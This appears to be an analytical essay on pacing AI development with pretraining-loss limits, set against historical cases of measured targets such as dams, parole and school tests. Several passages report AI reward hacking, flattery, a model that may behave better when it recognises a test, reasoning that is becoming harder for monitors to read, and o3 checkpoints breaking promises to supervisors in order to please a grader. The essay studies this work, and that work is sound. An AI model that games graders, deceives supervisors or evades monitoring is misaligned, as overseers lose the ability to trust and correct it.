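A limit based on prediction loss would apply to what a model has learned, regardless of how much computation its training took. Pretraining loss is the average penalty for a model's predictions after the first stage of training. Before each token in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1. For example, if the next three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the penalties would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.80.

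Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity, and they measure it on text that the model did not see in training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, as if the model were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses on a sample of the company's own code, although they would show competitors where it stood. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4, the model with which step-by-step reasoning became useful. Large advances in mathematics and computer security came at losses below 0.8. Soon after OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began to appear one after another in a single message thread.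 Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that methods for monitoring models would improve as quickly.

He proposes that developers agree not to train models below a set loss until they have reached a stated safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone. Loss has advantages over a benchmark because models have not outgrown it and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

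Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore be a precaution, like the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, rather than an estimate of where a known danger begins.

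It is also unclear how low loss can go, because some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.75 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, but only a ninth if it is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this problem, and also that companies are hard to compare and that loss does not reflect later training.

### The acceleration of 2026

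METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures, leaving out the company's unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The unreleased model had a loss of 0.732. Reaching 0.70 from there would take OpenAI about a year and a half at the old rate and about eleven weeks at the new one. At the new rate, developers who wanted a limit at 0.70 would have little time to negotiate it.

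The new rate may not last. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research at once. Anthropic's figures give this some support. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's data, the loss of its released models fell by 0.034 in the 23 months to February 2025 and by 0.042 over the next 21 months, only about a third faster. The loss of its unreleased models fell further, to 0.225 in November 2026, compared with 0.237 for the best released model. Anthropic has been speeding up too, but its published figures show nothing like a sevenfold jump.

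The choice of test text could also have exaggerated OpenAI's jump. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that recent models train more on code, which would help them predict OpenAI's code in particular. But Ivanov measured 19 models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and found that the main result changed little whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture of other texts.

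OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, have accelerated much less than its improvements in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this gap on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer, so a model with much better predictions might gain less than usual from extra reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, the same fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability in one generation of models and a small one in the next, which makes it difficult to set a limit years ahead.

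### Two companies, two rulers

A limit on rival companies has to mean the same thing for each of them, but loss per token depends on how each company's software divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's software divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.00. If the other's divides it into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 100/130, or about 0.77. Under a rule setting a minimum loss of 0.80 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue.

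Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that a limit on loss per token would work against Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees answered that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that it is easy, because loss can be measured per character instead. If the passage has 400 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. Davidmanheim's main objection was that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting. The Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation had similar trouble in the 1940s, when each had its own method of valuing dams.

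Counting characters does not make the companies' results fully comparable, because they also test on different texts. OpenAI's 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's 0.237 for Fable 5.2 therefore do not show which model predicts better. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had trained on. If the companies could read the text, they could prepare for it, most likely by training on as little similar material as possible. Someone they all trusted would have to keep the text secret and run the test.

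### The stronger model that would pass

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's losses in reply, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence came from OpenAI's data. The table combines the losses OpenAI published with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
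| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. OpenAI improved o1 and o3 mainly through reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length before answering. Pretraining loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Anthropic found the same thing in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

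Ivanov estimates that a limit holding loss constant would have left about half of the progress in the best downloadable models in place (52%, with a plausible range of 35–75%), so a normal year's improvement would take about 23 months. Among the 19 models he studied, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the index rose by 6.9 points a year when loss stayed the same, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best downloadable models. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' models, which might also improve faster than he estimates if a limit made every developer concentrate on later training.

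Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, and loss has an advantage over training compute. A company that learns to reach the same loss with half the computation escapes a compute threshold but not a loss limit. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred loss for this reason, since much of the recent progress seems to come from such savings. Efficiency kept some Claude models under the 10²⁶ compute threshold, but it would not have helped them avoid a loss limit.

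Loss can also mislead when a model becomes more confident. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on each of four yes-or-no questions. It gets all four right and has a loss of 0.51. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on three of the questions and 0.3 on the fourth, so it gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.31. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this effect and finds that the more accurate model does not always have the lower loss. The effect probably matters less over millions of tokens than the missing reinforcement learning does, but it is another reason not to read small differences in loss as differences in ability.

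### Looking worse on purpose

A developer near a prediction-loss limit would want its model to score badly, and Kaplan pointed out that a bad score would have almost no downside. Customers never use the raw model that comes out of pretraining, so they would not notice if it predicted text a little worse. A company could change how quickly it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add another objective alongside prediction, or leave the test text in a format that the model rarely sees. Each of these would make the loss look worse, but the finished model could be just as good after reinforcement learning.

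In an extreme example from critics of the proposal, a model gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears, however capable it is otherwise. An inspector would spot that trick, but a milder version is harder to see. Suppose that a common symbol makes up one token in a hundred, and that a model that used to predict it almost perfectly now gives it a probability of one in a million. Each appearance then has a loss of 13.8, which adds about 0.14 to the average. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of 0.84, worse than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the developer could later train it to predict the symbol again.

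A capability index is harder to game than prediction loss, because a company would have to make its product worse, which loses customers, or lie about the results, which an auditor might discover. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a loss limit is easier to game than it looks, but still harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought developers would find it harder to drift away from loss than from most other measures. A loss limit may therefore work between companies that distrust only each other's restraint, but fail if one of them is willing to cheat.

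### A push towards reinforcement learning

Even an honest company would respond to a limit by shifting work to whatever the limit didn't cover. Kaplan expects developers would take smaller base models and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning, or move some text prediction into that later stage, where it would no longer count toward the limit. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the same kind of shift occurs when two activities compete for the same resources and a rule makes one of them harder.

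Kaplan thinks the shift would be dangerous because flawed rewards can teach a model to cheat, and harder training makes the most of every flaw. He supports this with automated audits of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. 机器之心 gives their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, starting with the model that had the weakest base:

| Model | Misalignment score |
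|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

On these figures, models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But four models from one company are a small sample, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaves better when observed.

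OpenAI has the opposite fear. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Pachocki therefore expects current methods of auditing models to get worse, and both companies have already seen signs of this. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled its written reasoning better than earlier models when told to. Kaplan answers that monitoring models will improve too. Nobody has yet compared the two dangers in a way that would settle the question, for example by training a small base model heavily and a large one lightly until they were equally capable, then auditing both.

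### Several measures and resident evaluators

The two companies' positions are closer than the argument over GPT-4.5 and o3 suggests. Pachocki asked for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and a limit based on one of those other measurements could apply to o3. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much people are still involved in it.

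Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes some of these figures, including the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures are more closely related than loss is to what both companies say they fear, AI improving itself without human control. They also require much more judgment to measure. For example, two careful people could disagree about whether a model "performed" a piece of research if a scientist chose the question and corrected the result.

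Both companies have therefore agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, with access like that of their own staff. This access matters most for models that the public never sees. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Such internal models are the most likely to speed up research. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days between finishing a new model and using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators can test it first.

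Once the companies had agreed on a single loss limit, applying it would take no further judgment. With four or five measures, somebody has to decide what happens if the capability index rises quickly while the monitoring tests look fine. The evaluators would probably make or at least influence such decisions, so the arrangement would depend on whether the rival companies trusted them. Epoch also has to replace the benchmarks in its index as models outgrow them, so what a limit of, say, 190 allows would depend partly on later choices about which tests to include.

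### Limiting compute instead

Some critics would rather restrict what companies do than what their models can do. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, called limits on model ability a fundamentally bad way to slow development. A company that stops at a limit can keep discovering better training methods, so its next model may be much more capable once the limit is raised, or a competitor may steal the methods and ignore the limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists the same problem among Anthropic's objections. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap the computing power that companies devote to improving AI, and his second choice is a delay before they use new models.

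The thresholds in European and Californian law are based on the operations used to train one model, while such a cap would also cover all the experiments. McCandlish's statement weakens the case for thresholds more than the case for caps, because Kaplan accepts that compute is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though a single training run no longer needs a record amount of it.

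A cap, however, needs a definition of what counts as improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition is everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt safety research and service to outside customers, which would let companies use spare chips for those purposes, but they would rather count some harmless work than miss some that matters. Any exemption gives companies a reason to relabel their work. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units of computing power to improve its models, and a cap limits it to 30. If it can pass off 20 of those units as product development, it can report 30 while still using 50.

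Efficient training creates a different problem for international agreements, as backslashN points out. Several proposals rely on monitoring the largest computing centres, on the assumption that nobody can build a leading model anywhere else. Finding a better training method may take an enormous number of experiments, which inspectors could notice and a compute cap could slow. But once the method is known, a group with far fewer chips may be able to use it at an unmonitored site.

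## What the cases share and where they differ

A compute limit for AI companies would serve much the same purpose as the benefit-cost test did for dams, by letting rivals check a figure instead of relying on a promise. The other numbers had more varied origins. The table compares the five historical cases with the three from AI. For life insurance, it uses the American reserve formulas because the British law of 1870 prescribed none.

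| Case | Who distrusted whom | Judgement replaced | Who computes the number | Distance from the goal | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | Utilities, railroads and rival agencies distrusted the Corps of Engineers | Which projects are worth building | The Corps; others set the discount rate | Medium: omits many effects on rivers | Critics can dispute particular figures | Optimistic forecasts, neglected wetlands |
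| Life insurance | Customers and state officials distrusted insurers | Whether a company is sound | State officials at first, later the companies | Small for debts, large for investments | Exposed weak companies | Outdated tables, debts moved out of sight |
| Parole and sentencing | Courts, prisoners and politicians distrusted boards and judges | How long to hold someone | Officials or a private company | Medium: counts arrests, not crimes | More consistent decisions | Power moves to prosecutors, police bias enters the score |
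| School tests | Reformers and lawmakers distrusted teachers | Whether a school teaches well | State authorities | Medium: covers part of a subject | Better mathematics, visible neglect | Coaching, cheating, lost lessons |
| Inflation targets | The public distrusted finance ministers | How much inflation to accept | A separate statistics agency | Small | Steadier expectations | Less weight on jobs and house prices |
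| AI benchmarks | Government sponsors distrusted researchers | Whether research is progressing | A government laboratory at first, later mostly developers | Small for ranking methods, large for judging products | Fast comparison | Narrower research |
| Training rewards | Developers distrusted graders and models | Whether an answer is good | Developers | Small for mathematics, large for advice | More capable models | Reward hacking, flattery |
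| Limits on AI development | Lawmakers and rivals distrust developers | Whether a model is safe to build | Developers | Large: measures computation or prediction, not danger | Applies before safety tests are possible | Efficient or heavily retrained models escape |

### Where distrust explains most

Distrust best explains the choice of a measurable objective where an institution had critics before the objective was chosen and those critics could do real harm. This was true of the Corps after 1940, the federal parole board around 1970 and DARPA's speech programme in 1987. New Zealand's inflation target also fits, although the danger there was that employers and unions would ignore the government rather than attack it.

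Distrust alone is not enough to make an institution adopt a formula. Life insurers were distrusted in both Britain and Massachusetts, but only Massachusetts imposed one. The critics also have to be strong and the experts too weak to refuse, and somebody has to be able to build the formula, as Chicago's sociologists did for the Illinois parole board.

Other explanations fit the remaining cases better. Boston's reformers and, later, Congress imposed tests on teachers from above, as Scott's account of central control predicts. The Corps first counted benefits in the 1920s to sort a growing number of projects, and most AI researchers adopted benchmarks because shared tests made their work faster and easier to compare. MIT brought back its admission test mainly because the scores predicted who could pass its courses. Outsiders' distrust explains the use of training rewards least, since training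 cannot run without rewards.

Among the AI cases, limits on development come closest to Porter's account, because companies are offering to tie their own hands.

Distrust also explains why an institution accepted a number much better than it explains why it chose that particular one. People who need a number tend to use whatever is at hand. New Zealand's 2% ceiling grew out of a television interview, and Massachusetts borrowed its mortality table from British offices.

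### What went with lower costs

Eight cases cannot isolate what makes a number cheap or expensive to live with, but comparisons within them help.

An outside scorer prevents the crudest abuse, falsifying the result. New Zealand's central bank could not alter the price index used to judge it, whereas Chicago's teachers handled their own pupils' answer sheets. Phelps, an education researcher, thinks such opportunities matter more than the stakes. In the late 1980s, reports by John Cannell suggested that American educators were manipulating tests on a large scale, and later researchers cited them as evidence that high stakes inflate scores. Phelps's *Source of Lake Wobegon* reanalyzed Cannell's data and found no such evidence. If anything, artificial gains were associated with low stakes, which points to lax security. Chicago's records suggest that both stakes and security matter, because cheating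 rose when the city attached penalties to scores, and the suspicious gains vanished when it retested pupils under tight control. But an outside scorer cannot stop coaching or correct for where the police choose to make arrests.

A second measure can reveal inflation that honest scoring misses, as long as nobody gains much by raising it. American states' own tests have consequences for schools, while the National Assessment, the federal test, has few. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared more than 600 two-year changes in average scores on the two kinds of test, using results from 2009 to 2024. The states' tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more progress every two years. Over ten years that gap would add up to 0.25, roughly the gain in fourth-grade mathematics that Dee and Jacob credited to No Child Left Behind. Differences in the material the tests cover may explain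 some of the gap. A single badly designed test is unlikely to be the cause, since *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

The second measure is noisy. The federal test samples about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, and reardon and colleagues estimate that only about half of the variation in its two-year changes is real. Suppose a state's change is 0.10 standard deviations below average. The best guess from that figure alone is that the true change was about 0.05 below average and the other 0.05 was noise, which is as large as the inflation an auditor would be looking for. The federal test can therefore show that scores are inflated across the country without proving that any one state's scores are. Reardon and colleagues also find that in some circumstances a state's own results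 predict its true progress on the federal test better than the federal results do, because the state tests nearly everyone, so an auditor should use both.

Testing specialists have also tried putting audit questions inside the high-stakes test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, on mathematics tests in three grades where researchers had already documented inflation. The questions often worked as intended, although the design made inflation hard to detect. AI developers can do a similar check by reading a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that this check became much less useful once rewards depended on it.

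Exceptions seem to help when somebody reads the reasons for them. New Zealand's central bank publicly explained why it missed its target, and people kept believing in the target. Kentucky's bail judges faced no penalty for giving weak reasons, and they mostly carried on as before. No Child Left Behind, by contrast, allowed too few exceptions, and the government eventually excused whole states.

Weak incentives are the remedy that follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of competing tasks. They reduce the gains as well as the damage, since state schemes that only published school results had no clear effect on learning. They also may not prevent the damage. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, and its committee warned that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024), drawing on the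 work of the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, recounts that governments around the world still became intensely concerned with their rank, although no reward was attached to it. Florin and Porter discuss a more benign example. Porter's Toyota Prius has a large fuel-efficiency display that he never wanted, and it has made him drive more slowly and brake earlier.

### Troubled cases and unchecked discretion

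Historians are drawn to disputes, which leave more documents than quiet successes do, so these cases may make measured targets look worse than they usually are. Broader surveys partly support this. Gerrish (2016), in *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations*, combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies of public bodies that manage by targets and results. The average effect on performance was small, but it was substantially larger where managers followed good practice. George and van der Wal, in *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?*, also found that paying public employees by results has a small positive effect, which varies with the country and what researchers count as success.

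*Performance Management and Public Service Improvement*, a Wales Centre for Public Policy review for a Welsh government commission, is somewhat more favourable. It concludes that performance management systems can make services more effective and improve outcomes for users, though there is less hard evidence that they save money. They seem to work best when there are enough similar organisations to compare. Schools meet that condition, but the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI largely don't.

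These surveys suggest that the typical target does modest good. They could still miss some of the harm, because studies of performance also have to rely on some measure of it. For example, anyone who judged Chicago's schools by their official scores would have counted the gains from altered answer sheets as progress.

The harm done by unchecked discretion is even harder to count. Because COMPAS scores were on file, ProPublica could calculate how often they wrongly labelled people as high-risk. Nobody can do the same for a parole board that held ten-minute hearings and gave no reasons. Most mistakes of judgement go unrecorded, which makes judgement look better than it was. Where researchers have managed to compare judgement directly with scores, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did for bail judges, judgement has often done badly. Discretion can also hide a policy that nobody would defend in public,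 as Harvard's ratings of "character" did in the 1920s.

### A reward as an incomplete contract

Teachers who coach for a test and public officials who pad a forecast usually know what their institutions really want. An AI system in training may have no information about the goal except the score. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on computer science, economics and law to analyse this difference, comparing a reward with an employment contract.

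Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what a worker receives for every possible action in every possible situation. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Some gaps exist because the parties did not think of a situation, others because covering it would cost too much or because no court could verify what happened. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

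Rewards have gaps for much the same reasons. Designers cannot foresee everything, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a signal a system can learn from. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to go in circles hitting targets and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for an incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

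People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a worker is paid for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes faces none of these consequences and will knock the vase over if that is the quickest route.

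A rule against breaking things would not solve the problem. If the boxes hold medical supplies for people who are bleeding to death, the worker should probably ignore the vase, unless it is a sacred object and the patients would rather wait. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI system needs to be able to work out what the people around it would condemn, and that a fixed list of values cannot replace this ability.

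They also borrow two remedies from economics. The first is to weaken the reward for an easily measured task. A self-driving car rewarded heavily for speed may learn to ignore the courtesy that keeps traffic moving, which is much harder to score. The second resembles selling a firm to its manager, who then gains from anything that raises its value. A system that labels photographs on a social network might be rewarded partly for the network's growth, advertising income and lack of bad publicity. This broadens the goal, but each of these measures is still a proxy. OpenAI similarly broadened GPT-4o's reward by adding users' ratings, and the resulting model flattered users.

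The vase example is less convincing now than it was in 2018. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about what people approve of, and a current model asked to plan the move would very probably go around the vase. Developers also write down principles for their models. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats these principles as terms built into the model, which the model can use to criticise and rewrite its own answers in situations that its training examples did not cover.

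Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, replies that documents of this kind are not enough, because a society's norms keep changing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that norms and laws also have gaps. In its example, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local official sends a message urging the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions do not cover this, and general advice to respect the law and elected officials would not settle what to do. A human buyer could ask colleagues or a lawyer, and would have some idea of how customers might react.

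In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick up a group's norms by watching. They put a small language model into a group with two others to answer difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its messages followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Newcomers that could look back over the last ten debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the newcomer was a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. Extra software for inferring rules helped, but unevenly. When the other members also had pointless habits, the newcomers copied those along with the rule, and kept doing so after the researchers began to penalise it.

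The rules were made arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training. The result therefore applies more to the customs of a particular office than to vases, which people have written about at length. A model that knows a norm may also still break it when the reward favours something else. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models trained on a written character still learned to game tests when that earned reward, though some of the character survived.

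### When the number becomes the value

A metric can change what people want as well as what they do. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people whose values are rich, or still forming, enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions, though they haven't adapted it to their own lives. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who would not go to the opera with their friends because it involved too few steps on their Fitbits.

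People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Someone can count steps for a few months, ask whether they feel any healthier, and stop if they do not. Nguyen does not think capture is always bad, since many people buy a step counter because they want the push. The objection is that a value designed to be easily counted across millions of people will rarely suit any one of them. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder rocks on the standard difficulty scale, but was happy after switching to climbs that allowed elegant movement.

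American law schools show the difference between capture and ordinary incentives. After the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank them, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. Their administrators may have given in without changing their values. But many applicants stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and assumed the highest-ranked school was the best. Capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say that truth matters most and still judge every article by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture.

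*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that people and AI agents both tend to maximise a proxy once it becomes their core objective. This parallel needs some care, because training can make a model do what earns reward without giving it any notion of reward. The closest counterpart to value capture is a model that works out what its grader rewards and does that instead of what its developer or user wants.

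On an ordinary task, a reward-seeking model looks just like an obedient one, because the grader usually rewards what the developer intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other read the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

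They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run aimed only at capability. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the model's belief about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 the public used. But training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift towards what it believed the grader rewarded from 33 points to 86.

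The late version of o3 resembles Nguyen's academic, since its reasoning could acknowledge the conflict while it still acted on the grader's preference. But the test cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Nguyen's definition of capture depends on that distinction. A student who picks a highly ranked law school to gain influence over immigration policy is using the ranking and has not been captured by it. Nguyen's reason for regretting capture, that people flourish when they fit their values to their own circumstances, may not apply to a model, but a model's capture harms the people who rely on the model.

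### Harder searching, easier testing

Training is more likely than an employee to find a loophole because it makes far more attempts. Suppose a trick turns up by chance once in 10,000 attempts. A teacher who tries 20 ways of preparing a class has about a 0.2% chance of finding it. A training run with a million attempts will find it about 100 times and reward it each time. Every copy of the finished model may then use the trick, whereas most of Chicago's teachers did not cheat, even though they had the same incentives as the colleagues who did.

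Developers can test a model in ways that no school authority could test a teacher. They can put it in the same situation hundreds of times, or give two identical copies opposite beliefs and compare them. They can also replace a bad reward quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days, while most American states kept an 1868 mortality table into the 1940s. An employee has to agree to new terms and may ask for more money, but a model does not bargain over its next round of training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this could change if a system became strategic enough to protect its current reward, for instance by withholding information that would lead people to rewrite that reward.

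Repeated tests are less informative if the model recognises them as tests, and Højmark and colleagues give examples of this. One model chose what users wanted because it expected the graders to reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code accordingly. Changing a model's beliefs through training, instead of stating them in the test, was partly meant to avoid this problem.

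A developer can correct mistakes faster when its objective is easy to change, but that also makes the objective less reassuring to other people. Congress wrote the formula for the water-planning discount rate into law, and a New Zealand minister who wants the central bank to pursue a different goal must issue a public order. Opponents can see such changes and object to them. An AI company can change the weight of a reward without telling anyone, so publishing its rewards would do little for people who distrust it unless someone they trusted could also see when the rewards changed.
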